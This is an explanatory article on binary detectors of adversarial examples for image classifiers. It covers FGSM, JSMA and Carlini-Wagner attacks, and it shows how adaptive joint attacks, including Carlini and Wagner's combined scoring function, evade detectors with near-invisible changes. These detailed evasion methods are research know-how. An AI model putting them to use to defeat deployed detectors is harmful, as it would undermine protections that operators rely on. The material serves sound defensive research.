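# Binary detectors of adversarial examples and the adaptive attacks that defeat them

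## What are adversarial examples, and why try to detect them?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a machine-learning model misclassify it. The input is usually an image. The attacker changes its pixels by amounts that a person barely notices, if at all, and a neural network that labelled the original correctly mislabels the altered copy. The effect can persist when the image is printed and viewed through a camera. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, printed clean and altered versions of a picture of a washing machine and pointed a phone's camera at them. The phone's image-recognition app identified the clean print correctly but got the altered ones wrong.

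A binary detector is a second neural network, proposed as a defence, that labels each input clean or adversarial so that a system can refuse to act on a suspect image. Gong, Wang and Ku (2017) reported a simple detector with over 99% accuracy in *Adversarial and Clean Data Are Not Twins*. A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2017) evaded it every time in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*.

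### How a classifier scores an image

A computer stores an image as a list of numbers, one per pixel in greyscale and three per pixel in colour. Researchers usually rescale the numbers to lie between 0 and 1, though some keep the original range of 0 to 255. A classifier is a network that assigns such a list to one of N classes. Its final layer produces a raw score, called a logit, for each class. A function called softmax converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and the class with the highest probability is the network's prediction.

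Most experiments on detectors use small images. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale pictures of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, of ten kinds of object such as trucks and airplanes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains small colour pictures of digits from photographs of house numbers. MNIST is the easiest of the three to classify. Carlini and Wagner's standard network labels 99.4% of its images correctly, while the network they used on CIFAR-10 labels 91.5% correctly.

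Training a classifier requires a measure of how wrong it is, called the loss and written J(x, y) for an image x with correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which equals minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99% and about 4.6 when it is 1%. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each number that feeds into the loss, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Training uses the slopes for the network's weights to adjust them and reduce the loss, whereas an attacker leaves the weights alone and uses the slopes for the pixels to change the image and increase the loss.

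Suppose the classifier labels a clean image x correctly. An altered image x′ close to x is an untargeted adversarial example if the classifier gives it any other label, and a targeted one if the classifier gives it a wrong label that the attacker chose in advance. Targeted examples are harder to produce.

Saying that an adversarial example is close to the original image requires a measure of distance. L2 distortion is the Euclidean distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The maximum-change measure, written L∞, is the largest change to any single pixel, and papers usually write the limit on it as ε, the perturbation size. The two measures can give very different results. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.03, the maximum change is 0.03 and the L2 distortion is 0.84. If the attacker instead changes a single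 pixel by 0.84, the L2 distortion is the same, but the maximum change is 28 times larger and a person may well notice the dot.

### Why many tiny changes add up

An early report of adversarial examples in deep networks, *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), left their cause open. Its authors guessed that such images are so improbable that they almost never turn up in a test set, and yet so densely packed that one lies near virtually every test image. A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed a simpler account, and with it a very cheap attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

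x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(x, y))

Here ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, and "sign" keeps only the direction of each slope, +1 or −1. Each pixel therefore moves by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The attacker needs to compute the gradient only once.

It is easiest to see why this works in a linear model, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. Take an image of 784 pixels, weights with an average absolute size of 0.1, and ε = 0.03. The attacker adds 0.03 to a pixel where the weight is positive and subtracts 0.03 where it is negative. Each change raises the score by 0.03 × 0.1 = 0.003 on average, so all 784 together raise it by about 2.35. In a two-class model that converts the score into a probability with the logistic function, this can raise the probability of the wrong class from 27% to 79%.

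Random noise of the same strength does almost nothing, because the effects of the individual changes mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.1 and a coin flip decides the direction of each change, the typical shift is about 0.08. Larger images are harder to defend because the adversarial shift equals ε times the average weight size times the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so the same weights and ε would give a shift of 9.2.

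Goodfellow and colleagues tested FGSM on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits at the same ε.

It is unclear whether linearity is the real cause of adversarial examples in deep networks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, relay Tanay and Griffin's objection that the score of the unaltered image also grows with the number of pixels, so a larger shift need not matter more. The networks measured in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) were markedly less linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one, which is more direct evidence against the linear explanation. The worked example therefore illustrates the arithmetic but poorly describes what happens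 inside a deep network. The uncertainty also mattered for detection, because without a settled cause nobody could say in advance whether adversarial images share some regularity that a second network could detect.

Several other attacks appear in research on detectors. Iterated FGSM, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced in the phone camera work, takes many small steps instead of one. After each step, it moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε from its original value back to that limit. The target class gradient sign method (TGSM) picks a wrong label and changes the pixels to lower the loss for that label. An early version always used the label the classifier rated least likely.

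The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), from *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), changes one pixel at a time, choosing the one that most strongly raises the output for the target class while lowering the outputs for the others. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that JSMA reached a 97% success rate while changing only 4.02% of the input values per image, whereas FGSM changes nearly all of them. The Carlini-Wagner attack, an iterative search for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label, is stronger than either.

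### Why researchers turned to detection

The obvious defence is to train a classifier to label altered images correctly. In adversarial training, engineers mix altered images, with their correct labels, into the training data. Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to cut an MNIST network's error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%.

The protection was narrow. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, and trained on images from a one-step targeted attack. Against that same attack, with ε = 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, the network labelled 73.9% of images correctly, compared with 29.5% for a network without the extra training. When they ran the attack in many small steps, accuracy fell to 1.5%, hardly better than the ordinary network's 0.7%. They also tried training on the iterated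 attacks, but this didn't help.

Classifying altered images correctly is still an unsolved problem. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the most robust CIFAR-10 model has 93.6% accuracy on clean images but 75.28% under attack with ε = 8/255. The most robust ImageNet model has 62.12% accuracy under attack with ε = 4/255.

Detection seemed to avoid this difficulty, because a detector only has to decide whether an image has been altered, not what it shows. Gong and colleagues reasoned that if tiny differences can mislead a classifier so badly, a second network might use the same differences to tell altered images from unaltered ones. Others had similar ideas at about the same time, and Carlini and Wagner found ten detection schemes in seven papers from roughly one year.

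Detectors were also attractive for a practical reason: an engineer can add one to a finished classifier without retraining it. Metzen and colleagues, for example, froze the weights of their classifier and trained a small detector that branches off from one of its inner layers. They had semi-autonomous systems in mind, where flagging an image as suspect would be enough to switch off automatic operation, call in a human, and warn that someone might be tampering with the input.

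### Counting false alarms

A detector is only useful if it raises few enough alarms for people to respond to them. Two numbers describe its performance. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of clean images it flags. Neither means much without the other, since a detector that flags every image has a true positive rate of 100% but also a false positive rate of 100%.

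When attacks are rare, a detector can have high accuracy, the share of all inputs it labels correctly, even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, and that a detector has a true positive rate of 99% and a false positive rate of 1%. Out of a million inputs, it flags 990 of the 1,000 adversarial ones and 9,990 of the 999,000 clean ones, so only about 9% of its alarms are real attacks. Its accuracy is still 99%, while a detector that labels every input clean, and so catches no attacks, has an accuracy of 99.9%.

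This tends not to show up on test sets, because researchers often build them from equal numbers of clean and adversarial images. On such a set, the same detector would raise one false alarm for every 99 catches. When 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, its false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.1% just to get one false alarm per catch.

### What the attacker knows

Another weakness of the true positive rate is that it depends on who made the adversarial images. Carlini and Wagner therefore test each detector against three attackers, using a scheme from Biggio and colleagues.

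The zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector exists, and so builds adversarial examples to fool only the classifier. This is the weakest test of a detector, and one that fails it is of little use.

The limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector the defender uses and how the defender trained it, but doesn't have its parameters or the exact training data. The attacker trains a substitute detector on similar data, finds images that get past the substitute, and sends them to the real one. Adversarial examples for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. The attack relies on this property, called transferability.

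A perfect-knowledge attacker knows the parameters of the classifier and the detector, so they can compute the gradients of both and search for a single change to the input that fools both networks. This attack is adaptive, meaning that the attacker designs it against the specific defence in place, including the detector.

A detector that withstands an attacker with perfect knowledge should also withstand one who knows less, but the reverse does not follow. Perfect knowledge may still seem a lot to assume. Metzen and colleagues point out that a classifier's predictions often have to reach users, and so potential attackers, while a detector's output normally stays inside the system. But keeping the detector secret gives little protection if an attacker can train a good enough substitute without seeing the original.

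## How well did binary detectors do in their authors' own tests?

The first binary detectors were nearly perfect against the attacks they had trained on, but much less reliable against smaller changes and unfamiliar attacks. Gong and colleagues found this in a short set of experiments in April 2017. Metzen and colleagues at Bosch had found much the same two months earlier with a different design, and also showed how an attacker could get past it.

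### Training one network to spot attacks on another

Gong and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier, f1, on clean images, then attacked it with FGSM and TGSM to produce altered copies of its training and test images. They trained the detector, a second network called f2, to distinguish the clean training images (labelled 0) from the altered ones (labelled 1). The detector receives only the image and no information from inside f1.

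Third, they tested f2 on clean and altered test images separately. Fourth, in the second-round attack, they used f2's own gradient to perturb both groups again. The table gives the share of test images that each network labelled correctly. For f1 the correct label is the original class, and for f2 it is "clean" or "adversarial". An image that started out clean still counts as clean in the second round.

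| Test images | Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Classifier f1 | 99.14% | 82.79% | 93.78% |
| Adversarial | Classifier f1 | 2.13% | 15.00% | 24.53% |
| Clean | Detector f2 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Adversarial | Detector f2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clean, perturbed against f2 | Detector f2 | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial, perturbed again against f2 | Detector f2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

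In the first round, the detector caught nearly every altered image and wrongly flagged at most about 1% of clean ones. Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and also got close to 100% against FGSM and JSMA. They added that its designers had claimed no robustness on CIFAR, which seems to conflict with the CIFAR-10 figures above.

The classifier still labelled 15% of the altered CIFAR-10 images and about a quarter of the altered SVHN images correctly. These failed attacks aren't adversarial examples by the usual definition, but f2 flagged them along with the rest. This suggests that f2 had learned to recognise the traces that FGSM and TGSM leave in the pixels, whether or not the attack worked. If so, it can usefully alert a defender to failed attacks, but its success depends on the attacker using a tool that leaves those traces.

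The false positive rate on CIFAR-10 is also unclear. The table implies a rate of about 1%, but in a separate experiment on the same image set the detector labelled 99.96% of clean images correctly, a false positive rate of 0.04%. The difference matters if attacks are rare. When 1 input in 1,000 is adversarial, a rate of 0.04% gives about four false alarms for every ten attacks caught, compared with about a hundred at 1%.

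In these tests, Gong and colleagues also noticed an odd split in the detector's accuracy on adversarial images. It was close to 100% on some sets and close to zero on others, with nothing in between, while accuracy on clean images was always close to 100%.

### The second-round attack

A detector is itself a neural network, so small changes to an image might fool it too. Gong and colleagues wrote that their approach would be "seriously flawed" if their detector failed against a second round of attacks aimed at the detector itself. They wanted to know whether any adversarial image could get past the detector and, if so, whether it would still fool the original classifier.

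After the second perturbation, the detector f2 still flagged 100% of the adversarial images on all three image sets, to the two decimal places reported, and the researchers concluded that it was robust. They didn't report how the classifier f1 labelled the second-round images. The experiment therefore never measured whether a single image could fool both networks, which is what an attacker needs.

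The results for clean images were very different. Raising f2's loss on a clean image pushes the detector towards flagging it, and f2 flagged 99% to 100% of the clean images altered this way. Gong and colleagues called this a high false negative rate, although a flagged clean image is normally called a false positive. They did not think this was a problem, because their main aim was to block adversarial images.

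That view has some merit, because someone has tampered with these images and an alarm isn't really wrong. But an attacker might want false alarms. In the semi-autonomous systems that Metzen and colleagues had in mind, anyone who could trigger alarms at will could keep automatic operation switched off. The result also casts doubt on the claim that f2 is robust. It shows that f2 responds strongly to small changes chosen with its own gradient, and the only evidence in its favour is that the changes tested on adversarial images failed to push it the other way.

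Later work has sometimes misreported this experiment. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* (2018), an anonymous conference submission, claims that the detector "failed at second round attack" with nearly 0% accuracy. The detector failed that way against Carlini and Wagner's attack, which was designed differently, but it caught the adversarial images in the second-round attack that Gong and colleagues ran.

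### Smaller changes and unfamiliar attacks

The detector's weaknesses appeared when Gong and colleagues changed the attack but not the detector. They trained the detector on CIFAR-10 images altered by FGSM with ε = 0.03, which moves each pixel by just under 8 steps on the 0-to-255 brightness scale. They then tested it on adversarial images made with different values of ε. It caught 99.97% of the images at 0.03 and all of them at 0.1 and 0.3, but only 0.3% at 0.01, a change of about 2.5 brightness steps. Results on MNIST and SVHN were similar.

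How serious this is depends on how many of the images at 0.01 still fool f1, which the results don't include. If hardly any do, an attacker gains little by making the change so small. Metzen and colleagues' experiments suggest that many do. FGSM pushed their CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy below 30% with an ε of at most 4 brightness steps, or about 0.016. However, they used a different network, and 0.01 is smaller than 0.016.

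Based on this asymmetry, Gong and colleagues proposed that images made with a small ε form a superset of those made with a larger one, so training on small changes would also cover large ones. Kurakin and colleagues had instead dealt with a similar problem in adversarial training by mixing several values of ε. The experiment by Gong and colleagues is consistent with their proposal but doesn't test it directly, because they reported results for a detector trained at only one value. They also said that the linear account of adversarial examples could explain the pattern well, but wrote in their conclusion that this account did not seem right to them.

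Accuracy could also drop when the attack algorithm changed. A detector trained on FGSM images was over 99% accurate on other FGSM images but did poorly on images from JSMA, which alters only a few pixels. A detector trained on JSMA images did poorly on FGSM images. When Gong and colleagues trained a detector on a mixture of both, it was over 99% accurate on each. A detector trained on either FGSM or TGSM worked on the other, as one would expect, since both attacks move pixels by the same fixed amount and differ only in how they choose the direction.

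To explain this, they suggested that each family of attacks in effect produces its own dataset. They compared this to training on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. A network trained only on CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles will be bad at reading SVHN's house numbers, and vice versa, but a network trained on both can do both. Similarly, they argued, FGSM and JSMA images are "far away from each other", while FGSM and TGSM images are like the training and test halves of one dataset. The paper's title refers to the same idea. An adversarial image may look identical to its clean original, but to a network the two belong to different datasets. They admitted that "far away" was vague without a precise definition, and didn't supply one.

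If the hypothesis is right, a detector works only against the kinds of attack its designer thought of, and attackers can always devise others. Gong and colleagues illustrated the problem by moving an image partly in the FGSM direction and partly in a random direction at right angles to it, and mapping which combinations a classifier got wrong. Adversarial training corrected errors mainly along the FGSM direction. Many other combinations still fooled the network, as did a few that it had previously labelled correctly. They found the same limits in defensive distillation, which trains a classifier on the output probabilities of an earlier one, so detectors were not the only defence with this weakness.

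### A detector that reads the classifier's inner layers

Metzen and colleagues' detector takes its input from one of the classifier's inner layers instead of from the image itself. They trained it on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images and an altered copy of each, and used another 5,000 images to choose between versions. For most attacks, the detector worked best when attached to a middle layer, where the network has already extracted some abstract features but still keeps the image's full spatial resolution.

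They tested it against one-step and iterated gradient attacks and against DeepFool, which repeatedly estimates where the nearest class boundary is and moves the image towards it. They measured accuracy on equal numbers of clean and adversarial images, so guessing would score 50%. The detector scored above 80% against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% against those that cut it below 10%. These figures are lower than Gong and colleagues' 99%, but the attacks were harder to detect. The gradient attacks that limited the maximum change altered each pixel by at most 4 brightness steps, about half the change at ε = 0.03.

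They also tried larger photographs from ten randomly chosen ImageNet classes. Accuracy was at least 85%, except against the weakest setting of an iterated attack that limits L2 distortion, where a detector trained on that setting did no better than chance. A detector trained on a stronger setting of the same attack reached 78% on the same images. The images therefore contained a detectable pattern that the first detector hadn't learned, so an attack that one detector misses may still be detectable by another.

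That case was unusual. Metzen and colleagues generally saw the same asymmetry in ε that Gong and colleagues later reported. Detectors trained on small changes worked reasonably well on large ones, but those trained on large changes often missed small ones. *Detecting Adversarial Perturbations with Saliency* reports the same pattern for a detector that is given both the image and a map of how strongly each pixel affects the classifier's output.

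How well a detector worked against attacks it wasn't trained on depended on both the training attack and the dataset. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained on the iterated attack worked well on the weaker one-step attack, but not the other way round. On ImageNet, a detector trained on the one-step attack was 89% accurate against that attack but only 61% accurate against the L2 version of DeepFool. One trained on the version of DeepFool that limits the maximum change was between 81% and 91% accurate against all five attacks tested. On CIFAR-10, however, detectors trained on DeepFool transferred poorly to other attacks.

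Metzen and colleagues offered an explanation that fits these results better than a comparison with CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since neither dataset is a harder version of the other. They suggested that adversarial images lie slightly away from where natural images cluster, toward a nearby class boundary, and that a detector can learn to recognize movement in such directions. An attack usually has many possible perturbations to choose from. If two attacks choose in a similar and regular way, a detector trained on one should work on the other. An attack that chose irregularly would be hard to detect at all, and they proposed adding randomness to attacks as future work.

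More recent detectors transfer much better. The detector in *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) was trained only on a simple one-step gradient attack. In most cases it caught more than 90% of successful adversarial images from other attacks, with a false positive rate below 10%. NS, an older detector trained in the same way, worked only on attacks similar to the one it was trained on. In *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025), a detector trained only on FGSM averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient-based attacks. Most of those attacks are variants of FGSM, so this resembles the easy transfer between FGSM and TGSM. Its accuracy was 94.5% on TIPIM, the attack least like the others.

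*FeatureLens* (2025) covers a wider range of attacks, including Carlini-Wagner as well as FGSM. Its best detector averaged 95.2% accuracy over 16 combinations of training and test attacks. Different attacks therefore seem to share features that a good detector can use, and detectors transfer better between attacks than the hypothesis of separate datasets predicted. But all of these figures come from standard attacks that were not adapted to the detector.

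### An attack on both networks at once

Metzen and colleagues had already tried an attack that does take account of it. They called a perfect-knowledge attacker a dynamic adversary, and one with access only to the classifier a static adversary. The dynamic adversary starts from the clean image, x₀ = x, and repeats this step:

xₙ₊₁ = Clip_ε{ xₙ + α[(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓ J_cls(xₙ, y)) + σ · sign(∇ₓ J_det(xₙ, 1))] }

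J_cls is the classifier's loss for the correct label y. J_det is the detector's loss for the label 1 ("adversarial"), so raising it makes the detector more likely to label the image clean. The step size is α, and Clip_ε keeps the image within the permitted distance of the original. σ, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the attack gives to fooling the detector.

Suppose σ = 0.3. If both gradients point toward a brighter pixel, the attack brightens it by the full step α. If the classifier's gradient points toward a brighter pixel and the detector's toward a darker one, the attack brightens it by 0.7α − 0.3α = 0.4α. The attack therefore changes pixels most where the same change helps against both networks.

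At σ = 0, this is the ordinary iterated attack. At σ = 1, it ignores the classifier, so the attacker can succeed by leaving the image unchanged, since the detector already labels clean images as clean. To exclude such cases, Metzen and colleagues scored the detector only on altered images that fooled the classifier.

The attack used CIFAR-10 images with ε = 1, so no pixel could change by more than one brightness step out of 255. With σ at 0.3 or 0.4, the ordinary detector's accuracy fell close to chance, while the classifier labelled fewer than 30% of the images correctly. An attacker who knew both networks could therefore fool them at the same time with changes too small to see.

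They responded with dynamic training, which trains the detector against this attack. For each batch of training data, the attack generates new adversarial images using the detector's current gradient and a random value of σ, so it adapts as the detector improves. A detector trained this way stayed above 70% accuracy for every value of σ they tested.

The detector's 70% accuracy was better than chance, but it would be of little use in practice. If the detector were equally accurate on clean and adversarial images, and 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, it would catch 700 attacks in a million inputs and raise about 300,000 false alarms. The 70% figure also applies only to the attack the detector was trained on.

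Metzen and colleagues gave two possible reasons for the improvement. Dynamic training might leave fewer images that fool both networks, or it might scatter those images so irregularly that an attack following the gradient has trouble finding them. The difference matters because in the second case a better search would still find the images. Their experiment couldn't separate the two explanations.

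A joint attack had beaten an ordinary binary detector before Gong and colleagues published their claim of robustness. Their paper doesn't cite Metzen and colleagues, and their second-round attack used only the gradient of f2. They made their GitHub code repository, *gongzhitaao/adversarial-classifier*, read-only in 2022. They formally published the paper in 2023 at aiDM, a workshop on artificial intelligence and data management. The 20 references deposited with that version do not include Carlini and Wagner's paper, which had appeared six years earlier.

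## How did Carlini and Wagner evade the detector?

Carlini and Wagner merged the detector and the classifier into a single function and attacked that function. They used an attack they had developed the year before against ordinary classifiers. To make it work on both networks at once, they needed only a new set of scores.

### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM moves every pixel by a fixed amount and stops. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, instead treated an attack as a search for the altered image x′ that minimises

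‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′)

The first term is the squared L2 distortion, which keeps x′ close to the original image x. The second is a loss that pushes the classifier towards the attacker's chosen label t:

ℓ(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the classifier's logit for class i. The difference inside the brackets is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target class's logit. It is positive while another class has the highest logit and negative once the target class does. The attack follows the gradient of the whole expression in thousands of small steps.

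The number κ sets how far the target class's score must exceed the highest other score. Without it, the search would keep widening this gap and distort the image more than necessary. With κ = 0, the loss stops falling once the two scores are equal, and the search then only minimizes the distortion. The result is a low-confidence adversarial example, which only just gets the wrong label. A larger κ gives a high-confidence example, which is more distorted but also more likely to fool other networks.

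The constant c sets how much the loss counts relative to the distortion. If c is too small, the search stays too close to the original to change the label, and if c is too large, it adds more distortion than necessary. In tests on MNIST, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. It always succeeded with c above 1, but with more distortion. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps in each.

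The attack uses logits because no single value of c works well with probabilities. When a classifier is confident about a clean image, the target's probability is almost zero and barely responds to changes in the pixels. For one probability-based loss, Carlini and Wagner measured an average slope of about one millionth at the clean image and about one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is hundreds of thousands of times too large by the end. Logits change at a fairly steady rate along the same path, so one value of c can work throughout.

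### Making one network out of two

The detector has a single logit, Z_D, which is positive when it labels an image adversarial and negative when it labels it clean. The attacker needs an image that gets label t from the classifier and a negative Z_D from the detector. In a conference talk on the work, Carlini and Wagner describe the basic idea as adding the detector's loss to the classifier's and minimising the total. For Gong and colleagues' detector, they did this with a function G that treats "adversarial" as an extra class, numbered N+1:

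G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for the N ordinary classes

G(x)ₙ₊₁ = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ for the extra class (here n = N)

Z_F stands for the classifier's logits. If M is the largest of them, the extra class scores (Z_D + 1) · M, or M + Z_D · M. As long as M is positive, this is greater than M exactly when Z_D is positive, which is when the detector would flag the image. G therefore assigns flagged images to the extra class and all others to the class the classifier chose. Any image that G assigns to class t has fooled both the classifier and the detector.

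Suppose there are three ordinary classes, the target is class 1, and κ = 0. After some steps, the classifier's logits are 8, 6 and 2, so it already outputs the target label. If Z_D is 0.2, the detector gives a 55% probability of an attack. The extra class scores 1.2 × 8 = 9.6, which exceeds the target's 8, so the system flags the image as adversarial. The loss is 9.6 − 8 = 1.6, and the search continues.

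Now suppose that further steps lower Z_D to −0.1 without changing the classifier's logits. The extra class scores 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, which is 0.8 below class 1, so the image passes as class 1. The loss is zero, and the search turns to reducing the distortion. With κ = 1, class 1 would need a lead of at least 1, so the search would continue until Z_D reached −0.125.

This design also determines when the attack targets each network. The search starts from a clean image, for which Z_D is normally negative, so at first only the classifier's scores affect the loss. With κ = 0, the detector's gradient affects the search only when the changes start to trigger an alarm. Metzen and colleagues' earlier joint attack instead gave the detector a fixed weight at every step. Multiplying by M also keeps the extra score on a similar scale to the others, so one value of c works for both networks.

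M must be positive, but softmax doesn't guarantee this, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. If M were −2 and Z_D were 0.2, the extra class would score −2.4, which is below M, even though the detector had flagged the image. An attacker can keep M positive by adding a constant to all the classifier's logits before building G.

Yin, Rohde and Kolouri (2019) later ran into a related problem when they adapted G to attack their own detectors in *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training*. The search tended to get stuck, with the classifier's largest wrong-class logit switching between positive and negative while the detectors still firmly flagged the image. Attacking the classifier until it made a mistake, then attacking the detectors, was simpler and worked better.

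### Results on Gong and colleagues' detector

Carlini and Wagner rebuilt the detector and trained it on MNIST images altered with their own attack. It caught 98% of new adversarial images from an attacker who did not know about it. It also caught targeted examples after training only on untargeted ones.

The joint attack succeeded every time. Fooling the classifier alone took a mean L2 distortion of 2.05. Fooling the detector as well raised it to 2.31, an increase of 13%, which Carlini and Wagner describe as about 10%. If the distortion were spread evenly over an MNIST image, each pixel would change by about 21 brightness steps out of 255 instead of 19.

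On CIFAR-10, the detector failed even when the attacker did not try to evade it. To catch 70% of the adversarial images, it had to flag 40% of the clean ones. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, the detector would raise about 570 false alarms for every attack it caught. The joint attack needed less than 5% extra distortion.

The high false positive rate doesn't necessarily contradict the near-perfect CIFAR-10 results that Gong and colleagues reported. They trained and tested their detector on FGSM and TGSM images, whereas Carlini and Wagner used an attack that searches for much smaller changes.

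Carlini and Wagner used a very similar defence to test whether an attacker needs the detector's parameters. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, retrained the classifier itself with an extra class for adversarial images. In their own MNIST tests, the retrained classifier detected more than 99% of FGSM images and about 84% of JSMA images. They also reported that it detected at least 60% of attacks from someone who had built a close copy of the model.

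Carlini and Wagner's attack did much better against this detector. With full knowledge of the model, it always succeeded, with a mean distortion of 2.26. For the limited-knowledge test, they split the training data in half, trained one model for the attacker and another for the defender, and attacked the first to see whether the images would fool the second. This worked 98% of the time, with a mean distortion of 5.3. Against undefended models, the same procedure also worked 98% of the time, with a distortion of 5.1. An attacker without the parameters therefore has to distort images more than twice as much, but nearly all of that increase comes from having to fool an unseen model, and the defence adds only 4%. Carlini and Wagner report identical results for Gong and colleagues' detector but give no separate figures.

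### Why the two tests disagree

In the second-round attack, f2 still detected every adversarial image, while the joint attack evaded the rebuilt detector every time. Carlini and Wagner do not discuss the second-round attack in their account of the detector or report testing it on their rebuilt version. Any explanation for the difference is therefore an inference from how the two experiments worked.

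The starting images probably matter a great deal, because it may be much easier to avoid creating a pattern the detector recognizes than to remove one. Gong and colleagues started with images that f2 already flagged and tried to make f2 accept them. The joint attack starts with a clean image, which the detector normally accepts, and has to get it misclassified without the detector flagging it.

The second-round attack may even have made the pattern stronger. It appears to have used the same kind of fixed-size step as the first round. The step's direction came from f2 and should have made f2 more likely to classify the image as clean, but f2 had learned to flag images with this kind of shift. The ε experiment fits this explanation because f2 caught larger changes than those it had trained on but missed smaller ones. An attacker would therefore do better to make the total change smaller, which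 the joint attack does by penalising distortion at every step.

The second-round result is also weak evidence about images that the attack did not try. Carlini and Wagner point out that FGSM was designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible change. FGSM can overshoot a small region of images that fool both networks, while a search with thousands of steps has a much better chance of finding it.

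There could also be a numerical cause. If f2's confidence on an adversarial image was so high that the gradient of its loss rounded to zero, the sign step would have had no direction and would have left the image unchanged. Gong and colleagues' results don't show whether this happened. An attack on the detector's logit would be less likely to have this problem.

Both teams' measurements could be correct. Gong and colleagues found that one attack failed to fool f2, but they concluded that the detector was robust, which implied that other attacks would fail too. Carlini and Wagner needed only one successful attack to refute that conclusion.

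### The detector that reads inner layers

Carlini and Wagner also rebuilt Metzen and colleagues' detector, which takes its input from inside the classifier. It caught 99% of images from simple attacks such as FGSM. When they trained and tested it on their own attack, the best version had a true positive rate of 81% and a false positive rate of 28%. Training was difficult and very sensitive to the settings. Enlarging the detector, regularising it more strongly, attaching it to other layers, and combining several detectors did not help much.

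The joint attack used the same function G and produced images that fooled both networks. Mean distortion rose by 34%, from 0.169 to 0.227, a larger relative increase than for Gong and colleagues' detector. But a distortion of 0.227 spread evenly over a CIFAR-10 image still changes each value by only about one brightness step out of 255. Carlini and Wagner could not tell the altered images from the originals.

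Hiding the detector's parameters did not help much either. In a test with two detectors trained on separate halves of the data, 84% of low-confidence examples made for one also fooled the other. With high-confidence examples, 98% fooled the other detector, with a further 28% increase in distortion. The attacker in this test still had full access to the classifier.

These results do not settle how well Metzen and colleagues' hardened detector would do. Carlini and Wagner describe a detector trained in the ordinary way, on adversarial images made to fool the classifier, and do not mention dynamic training. Yin and colleagues describe the hardened method and then cite Carlini and Wagner's paper, among others, as evidence that such detectors do much worse against a strong adaptive attack. For the hardened version, that claim goes beyond the experiment Carlini and Wagner described.

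### How the other schemes failed

Seven of the ten schemes did not use a second neural network or an extra class. Most of these seven looked for a statistical difference between clean and adversarial images, but some of the differences came from the dataset or a weak attack.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's detector, for example, uses principal component analysis, which rewrites each image as a mixture of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the dataset. Adversarial MNIST images contained unusually large amounts of the patterns that vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border. The outer pixels of a clean MNIST image are almost always black, and an attack that can change any pixel brightens some of them. An attacker who knows this can leave the border alone. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose images have no such border.

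Another scheme compares groups of images to see whether they come from the same distribution. In Grosse and colleagues' tests, 50 FGSM images were enough to reveal an attack on MNIST. The method did not detect the Carlini-Wagner attack in a group of 100 MNIST images or in a group of all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.

Li and Li's blurring defence replaces each pixel with the average of a 3 × 3 block to try to remove small adversarial changes. This stopped 80% of low-confidence examples from fooling the classifier. But the averaging is equivalent to adding a fixed layer to the network, so an attacker can include it in the gradient calculation.

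The strongest defence was Feinman and colleagues' dropout scheme. Dropout randomly switches off some of a network's units, normally only during training. Feinman and colleagues kept it on after training, ran each image through the network repeatedly, and flagged the image if the predictions varied too much. When the attacker did not know about the scheme, it caught 75% of Carlini and Wagner's adversarial images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10.

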